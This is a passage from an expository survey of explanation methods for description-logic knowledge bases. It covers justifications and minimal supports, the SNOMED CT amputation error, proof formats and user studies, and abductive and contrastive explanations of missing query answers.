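| John is a professor | None | John |
| John heads mathematics | Heads of departments are professors | John |
| Computer science is a department; Matthew belongs to it | Departments with members have a professor as head | Nobody |
| Mathematics is a department; John belongs to it | Departments with members have a professor as head | Nobody |

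Ceylan and colleagues give the first three rows. The last row follows from the rule about departments with members, and they use the same pair of facts to explain why mathematics has a head. Matthew matters only as a member of his department, and the knowledge base does not imply that he is a professor. In the last row, John also matters only as a member, so the explanation would still hold if he were a student.

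This example also shows that we can't always turn a justification into a minimal support by removing its axioms. John heads mathematics, so by one rule he belongs to it. Mathematics is a department, so by another rule it has a professor. These two facts and two rules form a justification, because the conclusion doesn't follow from any three of them. But the two facts are not a minimal support, because the whole ontology also includes the rule that heads are professors, which makes the fact that John heads mathematics sufficient by itself.

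Each explanation in the table is complete without the others, so it is misleading to present any one of them as *the* reason for the answer. Even if the record that John is a professor is wrong, the university may still be right that it has a professor. If it deletes everything about John, the answer still follows from the facts about Matthew.

Several justifications aren't necessarily independent evidence, though. Both justifications for hiring Alice rely on her being qualified and on machine learning being an AI field, so both fail if either of these is false. A rival who sees only the justification by her publications might disprove A3 and find that the system still returns her name.

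The definitions don't rank the explanations either. "John is a professor" is as short as an explanation can be, but it adds little to the answer. The facts about Matthew are more informative to someone who wonders whether the university would still have a professor if John retired. Ceylan and colleagues also study a version of the problem in which users rule out certain sets of facts, for instance because they know the facts can't all be true together. The software then has to find a minimal support that contains none of those sets.

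How the axioms are written also affects how much an explanation contains. Peñaloza points out that "Franz is tall and a professor" can be written as one statement or two with the same meaning. If it is one statement, a justification has to include all of it, even if only Franz's height matters. The company could similarly merge T2 and T4 into an axiom that whoever publishes or works in an AI field is an AI expert. An explanation based on Alice's publications would then also mention a rule about work. To avoid this, researchers have proposed "laconic" justifications, which keep only the parts of axioms that the conclusion needs.

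### What suffices and what the program did

The deletion algorithm uses only the reasoner's yes-or-no result for each test, so it would find the same justification if the reasoner were a program that had memorised the right answers. The justification therefore shows which facts and axioms are sufficient for the answer, but it can't contain any information about the steps the reasoner took.

The deletion algorithm runs after the reasoner, so its explanation may not match the reasoner's route to the answer. This does not matter to someone checking whether T1 is sound, but it does to someone who wants to know what happened in a particular run. With A7 in place, the reasoner may have concluded that Alice is an AI expert from her publications, while the algorithm returns her work. The explanation would then give sufficient grounds for the conclusion, but not the ones the reasoner used. A record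 like MYCIN's history tree would have shown which route the program took.

Peñaloza calls methods that use the reasoner without looking inside it "black-box", a term that does not refer to trained models here. "Glass-box" methods change the reasoner so that it labels each new result with the statements behind it. In the hiring example, the reasoner could label AI-Expert(Alice) with T2, A3 and A4, and then Hired(Alice) with those three plus T1 and A1.

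Labelling adds very little overhead if the reasoner keeps only the first label it finds for each result. However, the label on the conclusion may include statements that the conclusion doesn't need, so developers often run the deletion algorithm on it afterwards. That gives a proper justification, but it also removes any unnecessary axioms the reasoner used, which an accurate account of the run should include.

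Keeping every label would give all the justifications, but it takes much more computation. Many reasoners normally stop exploring a possibility as soon as they find a contradiction, and to collect every justification they have to keep going. Even if a reasoning procedure always finishes, its labelled version can run forever. Peñaloza and his colleagues had assumed this was impossible until they found a counterexample. They later identified a class of procedures for which the problem can't arise, which included all those that researchers had previously extended with labels for description logics.

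The complete set of justifications for an answer is a faithful account of what the answer depends on. After any deletions, the knowledge base still entails the answer exactly when at least one justification is intact. Someone who has all the justifications can therefore predict whether a correct reasoner would still give the answer after any set of deletions. Justifications leave out intermediate results such as AI-Expert(Alice), which proofs include.

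### How hard the search is

The deletion algorithm needs one test per statement, so finding one justification with a fast reasoner is not much harder than getting the answer. Other questions about explanations are harder. In *Query Answer Explanations under Existential Rules*, Ceylan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2022) worked out how hard several of them are for minimal supports.

Checking whether a set of facts is a minimal support takes one test to confirm that the set entails the answer, plus one test per fact to confirm that the answer doesn't follow without it. If the ontology and the query stay the same and only the data grows, the check is about as hard as answering the query. If the query can grow too, the check can be harder than answering the query, even for a plain database with no ontology. This is because a program needs only one match with the data to show that the query holds,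 but must also rule out every possible match after removing each fact to show that the set is minimal.

The deletion algorithm may not find a small support, because the order of deletions determines which support it finds. For several common kinds of rule, deciding whether there is a support with at most n facts is NP-complete, even with a fixed ontology and query, so no known algorithm always solves the problem in time polynomial in the amount of data. The program doesn't need to check for minimality, since any set of at most n facts that entails the answer contains a minimal support that is no bigger. For some simpler kinds of rule, software can rewrite the ontology and query together as an ordinary database query, and the problem then takes polynomial time if the ontology and query are fixed.

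A user may also want to know whether a particular fact is relevant to the answer, meaning that it occurs in at least one minimal support. (Relevance also determines which facts get a positive score under some scoring methods.) The program has to find a set of facts that contains this fact and entails the answer, and show that nothing in the set is superfluous. Without the second step, Bob's publications in mathematics would count as relevant to Alice's hiring, because the full set of facts about hiring contains them and entails that she is hired. If queries can vary, these requirements put relevance one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, even without an ontology.

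Bienvenu and colleagues found that, for ordinary database queries, deciding whether a fact is relevant is harder than answering the query because a query can use the same relation more than once. Suppose a query asks whether someone manages a person who manages a person. The data lists the company's owner, Ann, as her own manager and as Ben's. The chain from Ann to Ann to Ben matches the query, but the fact that Ann manages herself is enough, because the chain from Ann to Ann to Ann also matches. If Ben manages nobody, the fact that Ann manages him is irrelevant, even though it occurs in a match.

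Longer chains are enough to make deciding relevance NP-hard, even though chain queries are easy to answer. Bienvenu and colleagues show that a program for deciding relevance in these longer chain queries could also decide whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, a well-known NP-complete problem. If a query doesn't repeat relations, or repeats them only to a limited extent, deciding relevance is no harder than answering the query.

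An ontology can bring the difficulty back even when a query doesn't repeat a relation. Suppose that managing people counts as both supervising and advising them. In a query for someone who supervises a person who advises a person, one fact about management can then match either part. Bienvenu and colleagues measure how many parts of a query can interact like this. They prove that when this number is limited, determining relevance is again no harder than answering the query for ontologies in DL-Lite_R, a simple description logic often used to query data.

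This result doesn't cover the hiring ontology, because T1 combines two conditions and T2 requires a publication in a particular kind of field, and DL-Lite_R allows neither. Bienvenu and colleagues show that once a language allows combined conditions, deciding relevance can be NP-hard even for a query as simple as Hired(Alice). That is the worst case, and a knowledge base with eleven statements poses no difficulty.

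### Amputating a finger

Much of the early work on justifications was about finding mistakes in ontologies. SNOMED CT, an ontology of clinical terms, once entailed that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. In *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, Baader and Suntisrivaraporn looked for the cause in a 2005 release with 379,704 axioms.

The plain deletion algorithm had not finished after 24 hours, but a version that splits the ontology in half took 26 minutes. If one half entails the conclusion by itself, this version discards the other half in a single step. Otherwise, it reduces each half in turn while keeping what it needs from the other.

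The search went much better when the program first collected the axioms that could matter. The program starts with the term "amputation of finger" and looks for axioms whose left-hand side uses only terms it has reached. It adds those axioms, counts the terms on their right-hand side as reached, and repeats the process. The resulting set always contains every justification for the conclusion. In this case, the set had 57 axioms and took 0.04 seconds to extract, and finding a justification within it took about half a second more.

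The method also worked on other parts of SNOMED CT. For a sample of 27,477 conclusions that one term falls under another, the program took about a second on average to find a justification, which had about seven axioms. About 68% of the conclusions had only one justification. The others had at least two, so a user who sees only one does not see them all.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reproduce the amputation error in a small ontology of twelve axioms. To represent a body part such as the hand, it uses three classes. HandE contains entire hands, HandP contains the proper parts of hands, and HandS contains both. SNOMED CT used this scheme because its description logic can't directly express that a part of a part is a part of the whole. The false conclusion has exactly one justification, with four axioms. (The symbol ≡ means that two classes have the same members.)

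| Axiom | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| AmpOfFinger ≡ Amp ⊓ ∃site.FingerS | An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger or part of one. |
| AmpOfHand ≡ Amp ⊓ ∃site.HandS | An amputation of a hand is an amputation whose site is a hand or part of one. |
| FingerS ⊑ HandP | Fingers and their parts are proper parts of hands. |
| HandP ⊑ HandS ⊓ ∃part.HandE | Proper parts of hands count as "a hand or part of one", and are parts of an entire hand. |

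The site of a finger amputation is a finger or part of one. That makes it a proper part of a hand, so it counts as "a hand or part of one", and the procedure meets the definition of a hand amputation. This conclusion is false but follows logically from the four axioms, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The justification doesn't show which of the four axioms is wrong, because removing any one of them would block the conclusion. Someone who knows some medicine has to read them. The mistake is in the definition of a hand amputation, which should refer to entire hands, HandE. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn recommend using the classes of entire body parts in both amputation axioms. Correcting the hand definition is enough to stop this inference, but correcting only the finger definition is not, because an entire finger is still part of a hand.

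The mistake is not visible in the form of the axioms, because axioms of the same form can also lead to a sensible conclusion. The same small ontology entails that an injury to a finger is an injury to a hand, and the justification for that conclusion also has four axioms. Two are the axioms about fingers and hands in the table, and the other two define injuries exactly as the faulty ontology defines amputations, with FingerS and HandS as the sites. This form of definition is right for injuries but wrong for amputations, because amputating a finger does not remove the whole hand.

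Deleting an axiom from a justification can be a poor repair. If the developers had removed the axiom that fingers are parts of hands, they would have lost the true conclusion about injuries along with the false one about amputations.

The justification in SNOMED CT itself had six axioms, because the ontology describes a procedure's location in a more complicated way, but the fault was the same. Peñaloza reports that these axioms exposed a systematic error in how the ontology represented body parts, and that the false conclusion about fingers and hands has since disappeared from it.

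## Proofs and how well people understand them

A justification lists the statements that a conclusion depends on and leaves the reader to work out how they combine. This can be hard even when every statement looks reasonable. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, use an example with five axioms:

- Every cell culture contains a cell, and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
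- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

These axioms entail that there are no cell cultures, and removing any one of them blocks the conclusion. Suppose that something is a cell culture. It is a material object, so it contains an atom. It contains only cells, so that atom is a cell, and every cell is a compound. But no atom is a compound, so there can't be any cell cultures.

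An intermediate step in this argument is that a cell culture contains an atom that is also a cell, which no biologist would accept. This step follows from the claims that a cell culture contains an atom, which is true, and that it contains only cells. The error is therefore probably in the word "only". Whoever wrote the axiom presumably forgot that the ontology also counts atoms as contents. The justification contains the same mistake, but it is much easier to find when the absurd intermediate step is written out.

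The word "only" can mislead readers in another way. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) warns that "every A has only rs that are Bs", written A ⊑ ∀r.B, does not imply that any A has an r. Suppose the hiring company adds an axiom that every trainee publishes only in AI fields. A trainee who has never published anything satisfies this axiom, because none of their publications are outside AI, even though the English wording suggests that trainees publish. T2 requires at least one publication in an AI field, so the new axiom doesn't make trainees AI experts.

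The same misreading can make an axiom in a justification look superfluous. Suppose that every A has only rs that are both Bs and Cs, and that nothing is both a B and a C. There can still be As, as long as they have no rs. Ruling them out requires a third axiom, that every A has an r. A reader who already assumed that every A has an r won't see why the third axiom is needed.

### From a justification to a proof

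A proof fills in the intermediate statements. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) defines a proof as a network of inference steps that starts from statements in the knowledge base and ends in a single conclusion. The premises of each step must entail its result, and the steps can't be circular. Many systems take their steps from a calculus, which is a fixed set of inference rules. One common rule derives "every C is an E" from "every C is a D" and "every D is an E".

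With small steps, a proof that the company hires Alice looks like this:

| Step | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice publishes in machine learning (A3); machine learning is an AI field (A4) | Alice publishes in an AI field |
| 2 | Result of step 1; whoever publishes in an AI field is an AI expert (T2) | Alice is an AI expert |
| 3 | Result of step 2; Alice is qualified (A1) | Alice is qualified and an AI expert |
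| 4 | Result of step 3; the company hires qualified AI experts (T1) | The company hires Alice |

Few people need all four steps. We can merge steps 1 and 2, and steps 3 and 4, which leaves a two-step proof with "Alice is an AI expert" as the intermediate conclusion. We can also merge all four into one step from the five statements to the final conclusion. As Borgwardt and colleagues point out, a justification is in effect a very short proof.

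Researchers have proposed several measures for comparing such proofs, which Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of EL Proofs*, connect to different ways of reading. Size is the number of statements in the proof, counting repeats, and matters most to someone who has to read all of it. Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a starting statement to the conclusion. It matters to someone who is looking for an error and follows one suspicious branch back to its source. Cutwidth is roughly the number of statements that a reader has to keep in mind at once when reading the proof as a list in the best possible order. The bushiness score divides the size by the number of levels. For Alice, the measures come out as follows:

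| | Four steps | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Depth | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cutwidth | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bushiness | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3 |

Merging steps makes the proof smaller and shallower, but the reader has to combine more statements at once. A fifth measure, step complexity, uses the form of each step's statements to estimate how hard the step is. Its inventors developed it for justifications and tested it with users.

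### Three calculi compared

Two calculi can produce differently shaped proofs from the same axioms. Suppose eight axioms form a chain, from "every A₀ is an A₁" to "every A₇ is an A₈", and we want to prove that every A₀ is an A₈. ELK, a widely used reasoner for a family of simple description logics called EL, extends a result only with an axiom from the ontology, so it adds one link at a time and the proof has a depth of 7. A calculus that can also join two derived results can prove each half of the chain separately and then join them, which gives a depth of 3. Both proofs contain 15 statements, but the deeper one has a cutwidth of 2 and the shallower one a cutwidth of 4.

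*The Shape of EL Proofs* compares ELK's calculus with one from a textbook ("Textbook") and one from an early paper on EL ("Envelope"), using 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies. Textbook, the calculus that can join derived results, produced shallower proofs than both of the others in 1,503 cases. Its proofs had a higher cutwidth than ELK's in 1,486 cases and never a lower one. ELK's proofs were smaller than Textbook's in 584 cases and smaller than Envelope's in 1,025, and their steps were usually simpler.

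Alrabbaa and colleagues conclude that ELK's calculus is generally better for explanations, while Textbook's shallow proofs may suit displays where scrolling is a nuisance. They didn't test this on readers. The software they used returns only one proof per conclusion and seems to favour shallow ones, so Textbook could have produced more linear proofs than it did.

When a reasoner supplies many possible steps, software can search them for the best proof. Alrabbaa and colleagues (2020) found that the difficulty of this search depends on whether a proof may reuse its results. In a tree-shaped proof, a result that is needed twice appears twice, each time with its whole derivation. The size of a derivation is then one plus the sizes of its premises' derivations, so the software can build up the smallest derivations in order, much as a route planner finds shortest paths. This takes polynomial time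 in the number of possible steps. If later steps can reuse a result, the shortest way to derive a statement depends on what the rest of the proof already contains, and finding the smallest proof is NP-complete. In their experiments on the same 1,573 conclusions, the two searches always found equivalent proofs. Minimising depth also takes polynomial time, according to *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning* (2023).

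A proof chosen for its size is only an approximate record of what the reasoner did. ELK can return the inference steps it performed, so a proof built from them contains real steps of its reasoning. But the smallest proof may not be the one ELK first used to reach the conclusion. For the comparison of calculi, the researchers also removed bookkeeping statements and redundant steps from the raw traces to avoid confusing people.

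### Eliminating terms one at a time

EL can't express "only", "or" or "not", so ELK's rules don't cover the axiom about cell cultures. For richer languages, *Finding Small Proofs* introduces a method that doesn't need a calculus. The premises of a proof usually contain terms that are missing from the conclusion. The software starts from a justification and eliminates these terms one at a time. Each time, a "forgetting" tool rewrites the statements without the term while preserving everything they entail about the remaining terms. The software then links each new statement to a smallest set of earlier ones that entails it.

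One of their examples, with everyday words in place of the letters, has three axioms. Every lecturer is a teacher, every teacher teaches some course, and anyone who teaches anything is a member of staff. The goal is to prove that every lecturer is a member of staff.

1. Eliminating "course" gives "every teacher teaches something".
2. Eliminating "teacher" gives "every lecturer teaches something".
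3. Eliminating "teaches" gives "every lecturer is a member of staff".

If the software eliminates "teaches" first, it immediately gets "every teacher is a member of staff", and eliminating "teacher" completes the proof. This version is shorter but less helpful to someone who doesn't see why teachers are staff, so the software tends to leave relations such as "teaches" until late.

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, made these proofs available in Evee, a software library with plug-ins for the ontology editor Protégé. Evee can also optimise ELK's proofs for size or depth and extract more detailed proofs from the internal steps of the forgetting tool Lethe. For 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies, the detailed proofs were on average 90% larger than the elimination proofs, and their average step was 10% less complex. But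 their hardest step was 29% more complex, which the researchers take as a sign that elimination proofs can hide complex inferences.

A companion web application, Evonne, displays the proofs. Users can open and close branches, or start with the justification and the conclusion and reveal intermediate steps from either end. They can also list terms they already know, so that Evonne omits explanations for axioms that use only those terms.

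Like the justifications they start from, elimination proofs reveal nothing about the route a reasoner took.

A language model can also write a proof. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, gave several language models a conclusion and a shuffled list of axioms, and used logic to check each step of their proofs. The best performer was o4-mini, which newer systems have since overtaken. When the list contained as many irrelevant axioms as relevant ones, 80% of its correctly formatted proofs were entirely correct. This fell to 56% when there were twenty irrelevant axioms for each relevant one. A proof that passes the check is valid regardless of how the model produced it, but it is not evidence of how the model works internally. The check requires formal notation, so Yang and colleagues could not apply it when they gave the axioms in English.

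### Do people understand them?

*In the Head of the Beholder* argues that logic-based systems, though often described as "explainable by design", are "not necessarily understandable by design" for laypeople. The design guarantees that every conclusion has a proof that a machine can check, but people who read the proof may not follow it, and we can only find out by asking them. The paper reports four studies that did so. Its main hypothesis was that people with different levels of experience or ability would do best with different formats.

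| Study | Participants | Material | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 students who knew some logic | Four proofs on medical topics | Tree or text; long or short |
| II | 101 people online | Logic tasks with invented words | Score on a reasoning test against score on the tasks |
| III | 173 people online | Four proofs with invented words | Tree or text; static or interactive |
| IV | 108 people online | Two proofs with letters for terms | Tree or text |

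In Study I, which Borgwardt and colleagues first reported in 2020, each student saw all four formats, each with a different proof. The topics included cell cultures and the amputated finger. The long versions spelled out trivial steps, such as inferring that whatever is both an atom and a cell is an atom. Students talked through each proof aloud, rated its difficulty, and ranked the formats at the end.

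The 16 students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether the proofs were shown as trees or text. In the final ranking, where 1 was easiest, the short tree had a median of 1.5, the short text and the long tree had 2, and the long text had 3.5. One student put the long text first, and the other 15 placed it third or fourth. The student who put it first liked its redundancy and thought such wording might help when a proof is complex and its subject unfamiliar. More experienced students tended to find the proofs easier, but experience didn't affect which format they found easier.

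The trees in Study I used logical symbols and the texts used English, so the study can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the notation. Many students struggled with steps in the trees that combined ∀ ("only") and ∃ ("some"), but did much better with the same steps in English or when they saw them again.

But novices sometimes understand logical symbols as well as English keywords, or better. In *The Efficacy of OWL and DL on User Understanding of Axioms*, Alharbi, Howse and colleagues (2017) gave 60 novices axioms about mythical creatures. Half saw logical symbols and half saw the Manchester syntax, which uses English keywords, as in "Demon SubClassOf hates only Goblin". Both groups had a sheet that explained the notation. They understood single axioms about equally well, but the group with symbols did significantly better in two of the twelve comparisons that involved inferences.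 For inferences such as "things like only spirits", 83% of its answers were correct, compared with 59% in the other group. Alharbi and colleagues suspect that people misread the keyword "Range", a familiar word that has a technical meaning here.

In Study I, participants also sometimes knew enough about the subject to find an axiom dubious, and then stopped paying attention to the proof. The later studies therefore used invented words or letters, and wrote the statements in English in both the trees and the texts. A typical axiom was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes."

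The researchers also wanted a better measure of ability than students' opinions of their own experience. In Study II, they tried ICAR16, a standard test with 16 questions on patterns, number and letter series, verbal reasoning and rotated shapes. Participants also decided which statements followed from a set of axioms and which could fill a gap in a tree proof. Their ICAR16 scores accounted for 30% of the variation in their scores on these logic tasks, so the researchers used ICAR16 to measure ability in the next two studies.

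Study III is the main test of whether the format affects understanding. Each participant saw a static tree, an interactive tree, a static text and an interactive text. The interactive tree started with only the conclusion, and users clicked to reveal the premises behind each statement. The interactive text started with its first sentence and revealed the rest one at a time, and clicking on a sentence highlighted its premises (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021, *In the Hand of the Beholder*). Participants then answered three questions about each proof, such as which statement could replace a given step without breaking the rest.

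The researchers found no significant difference between the four formats in the number of correct answers or in how comprehensible people rated each proof just after reading it. This was true of people with both high and low ICAR16 scores. When participants ranked the formats at the end, they placed the static tree above the static text, and the interactive tree above both texts. These preferences were weak and came mostly from people with high ICAR16 scores. Making a tree or a text interactive did not significantly improve its ranking.

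People liked trees better but did not demonstrably understand them better. The lack of a difference is only weak evidence that the formats are equally good, because the average score was 2.36 out of 12, and even people with high ICAR16 scores averaged 2.87. When nearly everyone does badly, a test is unlikely to reveal that one format is better. The low scores fit the warning that explainable systems may not be understandable, but the questions were also hard, and someone could follow a proof without being able to answer them.

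Study IV used easier proofs and showed each participant either only trees or only text. The average score rose to 2.30 out of 6. This time, ICAR16 scores did not significantly predict how well people did on the proofs. The planned comparison of the formats at different levels of ability therefore no longer made sense, and the researchers ran no further tests. The paper's discussion cites both Study III and Study IV as finding no advantage for either format, but the results of Study IV include no such comparison.

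The online participants may not have tried very hard. Everyone received the same payment regardless of effort, and several finished the larger studies in under 15 minutes and still passed the attention checks. Most participants had never worked with formal logic, so they differ from the engineers and domain experts who would normally read these proofs.

The invented words also kept participants from using the proofs to spot false statements, which is one of the main reasons for having a proof. A biologist can find the error about cell cultures by noticing that no atom is a cell, but nobody can notice that a statement about woals and luxis is false. Studies II to IV therefore tested whether people could follow the logic, not whether a proof helps them find a mistake in an ontology. The researchers wrote all the proofs by hand to resemble the output of existing tools, so the studies don't show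 how well people handle the tools' real output. None of the four studies compared proofs with bare justifications, where the researchers expect a larger effect than between trees and text.

*On the Eve of True Explainability* reports a small study of Evee that comes closer to real use. Ten people who often work with description logics generated proofs from existing ontologies, one of which was modified for the study, and compared the proofs in pairs. Six found an elimination proof easier than Lethe's detailed proof of the same conclusion, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another task, seven found the steps of an ELK proof easier than those of an elimination proof that Evee had optimised for size. All ten preferred a size-optimised ELK proof to the one that Protégé's existing plug-in displayed. They disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is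 generally easier than a short one with intricate steps, and some thought people would get used to the intricate steps. The interviews did not test how well the participants had understood the proofs.

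## Explaining an answer the knowledge base does not give

Justifications and proofs both start from an answer that the knowledge base entails, but it does not entail Hired(Bob). The company doesn't hire Bob in some of the situations that fit all ten statements, but it does in others, for instance because he also works in machine learning and nobody has entered this in the data.

A single situation in which Bob doesn't get the job is enough to block the entailment, so describing one is a kind of explanation. But it shows only one way things could be, and doesn't identify what would have made the entailment hold.

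In a database that counts missing facts as false, "why not?" is much like "why?", because someone can answer it by listing the conditions that an individual fails. Under the open-world assumption, the individual hasn't failed any condition, and the knowledge base lacks the statements that would settle the matter. Every justification comes from the stored statements, so "why?" has a limited number of possible answers, but an answer to "why not?" has to mention missing statements, which have no natural limit.

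The company could add the axioms that it hires only AI experts and that no theorist is an AI expert. Together with T3, A5 and A6, which imply that Bob is a theorist, these axioms would form an ordinary justification for the conclusion that the company doesn't hire him. Without such axioms, an explanation has to be based on what is missing from the knowledge base.

### What would be enough

Abduction is the search for assumptions from which a missing conclusion would follow. A doctor does something similar when looking for a disease that would account for a symptom. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) lists explanation, diagnosis and repair among the uses of abduction.

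Mahmood and colleagues define an abductive hypothesis for a missing answer Q as a set H of facts, in the vocabulary of the knowledge base K, that meets three conditions:

1. K ∪ H is consistent, meaning that some situation makes all of it true.
2. K ∪ H ⊨ Q.
3. No smaller set contained in H meets conditions 1 and 2.

They list four hypotheses for Hired(Bob) and use a fifth, AI(Math), to make a separate point. Each consists of one fact.

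| Hypothesis | How Hired(Bob) would follow |
|---|---|
| Hired(Bob) | It is the missing answer itself. |
| AI-Expert(Bob) | Bob is qualified (A2), so T1 applies. |
| publishesIn(Bob, ML) | Machine learning is an AI field (A4), so T2 makes Bob an AI expert. |
| worksIn(Bob, ML) | Machine learning is an AI field (A4), so T4 makes Bob an AI expert. |
| AI(Math) | Bob publishes in mathematics (A5), so T2 makes him an AI expert. |

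The definition also allows some absurd two-fact hypotheses. One is publishesIn(Bob, Alice) and AI(Alice), which would mean that Alice is an AI field and Bob publishes in her. The knowledge base doesn't rule this out because it has no axiom that people aren't fields.

### Getting rid of useless hypotheses

The trivial hypothesis, Hired(Bob), meets all three conditions, but Bob learns nothing from it. Asking for the smallest hypothesis doesn't exclude it, because it is a single fact, and no hypothesis can have fewer.

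Preferring hypotheses that assume as little as possible makes the problem of trivial explanations worse. *Why not?* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this preference called semantic minimality, which rejects a hypothesis if, together with the knowledge base, it entails another hypothesis that doesn't entail it in return. Suppose that if Bob publishes in machine learning, he is an AI expert, and that if he is an AI expert, the company hires him. Neither implication holds in reverse, so semantic minimality selects the trivial hypothesis that the company hires Bob. If we exclude that hypothesis, it selects AI-Expert(Bob), which only helps someone who already knows what counts as an AI expert.

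Another approach is to restrict the vocabulary. If hypotheses may use only the relations publishesIn and worksIn, exactly two remain, publishesIn(Bob, ML) and worksIn(Bob, ML). But a restriction meant to exclude the trivial hypothesis can also exclude good ones. *The More the Merrier* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, paraphrased here in everyday words. A company hires anyone who is qualified and trusted, and it trusts anyone who has a reference and knows someone it has hired. Bob is qualified and knows Carol. One hypothesis is that Bob has a reference and the company has hired Carol. This hypothesis is informative, but banning the word "hired" would exclude it.

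*Explanations for Negative Query Answers under Existential Rules* (Ceylan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the user supply a finite list of candidate facts from which every explanation must be drawn. The company's staff could limit the list to things that an applicant might plausibly have done. A missing answer may then have no explanation, whereas an answer that does follow always has a minimal support.

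If facts could never contradict each other, the software could check whether the list contains an explanation by adding the whole list and seeing whether the answer followed. When facts can clash, it has to choose among them, and the number of possible choices grows quickly. *Why not?* shows that the same difficulty arises with a restricted vocabulary, even for a simple description logic. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each variable is either true or false. For each variable, the vocabulary provides two contradictory facts, one for "true" and one for "false", and the missing answer follows only if the chosen facts solve the puzzle. Deciding whether a hypothesis exists is therefore NP-complete.

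None of these methods rules out the implausible hypothesis AI(Math) unless someone leaves it off the list or bans its vocabulary. An axiom that no theory field is an AI field would exclude it, because the data lists mathematics as a theory field. The software can reject an absurd hypothesis only if it conflicts with something people have written down.

Even a sensible hypothesis states only what would be enough for the answer to follow. The hypothesis publishesIn(Bob, ML) is the same whether Bob has no machine-learning paper or has one that nobody entered. Such a paper isn't a requirement either, since the company may hire people on other grounds.

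The explanation isn't advice either. Bob might manage to publish in machine learning within a year or two, but he can't turn mathematics into an AI field, and the definition doesn't distinguish between these two changes. Explanations that propose changes to a trained model's inputs raise the same problem. And if the company doesn't follow T1, Bob could publish the paper, appear in the query results and still not get the job.

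### Why Alice and not Bob

Bob may ask more specifically why the system returns Alice and not him. In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a "difference condition" for answering such questions. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of Q's failure to happen. Q is called the foil.

A justification for one person and a hypothesis for another may not show how the two differ. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about job interviews. Qualified people with a journal article get an interview, and people are qualified if they lead a research group or have funding. Alice has a journal article, a group and funding, while Bob has only a paper at AAAI, a conference. A justification might explain Alice's interview by her article and her group. A hypothesis that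 would get Bob an interview might be that AAAI is a journal and that he has funding. Bob would then be comparing her group with his lack of funding, when the simpler contrast is that she has funding and he has none on record.

Mahmood and colleagues build the comparison into the definition. They take a justification J(P) for the answer that follows, a hypothesis H(Q) for the foil, and a justification for the foil that uses this hypothesis. If Jₜ(Q) is the part of the foil's justification that the knowledge base already contains, the contrastive explanation is

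⟨J(P) ∖ Jₜ(Q), Jₜ(Q) ∖ J(P), H(Q)⟩.

The three parts are what matters only for Alice, what matters only for Bob, and what is missing for Bob. The subtraction sign has a special meaning. It removes statements that both sides share, and also those that match once we replace Alice with Bob. (The published definition has an "or" where the paper's own examples need an "and". With "or", the matching statements would stay.)

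For the hypothesis publishesIn(Bob, ML), the comparison goes like this:

| Alice | Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, A4 | T1, T2, A4 | Both sides share these, so they drop out |
| Qualified(Alice) | Qualified(Bob) | These match, so they drop out |
| publishesIn(Alice, ML) | publishesIn(Bob, ML), missing | This is the difference |

The explanation is that Alice publishes in machine learning and the knowledge base has no such fact about Bob.

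Simpler definitions give worse explanations. If we list every statement that occurs in only one of the two justifications, we get four facts about qualifications and publications, but no indication of which one is missing. If we follow Lipton's wording literally and combine Alice's justification with the bare hypothesis, AI(Math) appears without the fact that Bob publishes in mathematics, so a reader couldn't tell what the status of mathematics has to do with him.

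The hypothesis worksIn(Bob, ML) also gives a contrastive explanation, but its two sides match less well. Alice's side contains her publication and T2, while Bob's contains T4 and the missing fact about work. Mahmood and colleagues measure this mismatch by counting the statements on either side that have no counterpart on the other. This explanation scores 4 and the one about publications scores 0, so they prefer the one about publications.

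For contrasts between individuals, the software can always reach a score of 0 by taking a justification for Alice, replacing "Alice" with "Bob", and checking which of the resulting facts are missing. In one family of examples, a conclusion has exponentially many justifications but only one preferred contrastive explanation, because the axioms are the same on both sides of the contrast and are left out of the explanation.

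The explanation also depends on whom we compare Alice with. Mahmood and colleagues add Carl, who publishes in machine learning but has no recorded qualification. The relevant difference between the two is that Alice is qualified. They describe Carl as not qualified, but the knowledge base only lacks information on whether he is.

### Why a theorist and not an AI expert

A contrast can also involve two concepts and one individual. The knowledge base entails that Bob is a theorist, and Mahmood and colleagues ask why he is a theorist and not an AI expert. They don't work out an answer, but their definition gives several.

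The justification for Theorist(Bob) consists of T3, A5 and A6. If Bob also published in machine learning, T2 and A4 would imply that he is an AI expert. The two derivations share no statements, so this explanation contains all six, including the missing statement that Bob published in machine learning.

The hypothesis AI(Math) gives a shorter explanation. Both derivations now use the fact that Bob publishes in mathematics, so the explanation omits it. This leaves T3 and A6 on one side, and T2 and the missing AI(Math) on the other. That is, publishing in a theory field makes someone a theorist, publishing in an AI field makes someone an AI expert, and the knowledge base lists mathematics only as a theory field. AI(Math) was useless as a suggestion for Bob, but it answers this question well because it identifies what separates the two classes in his case.

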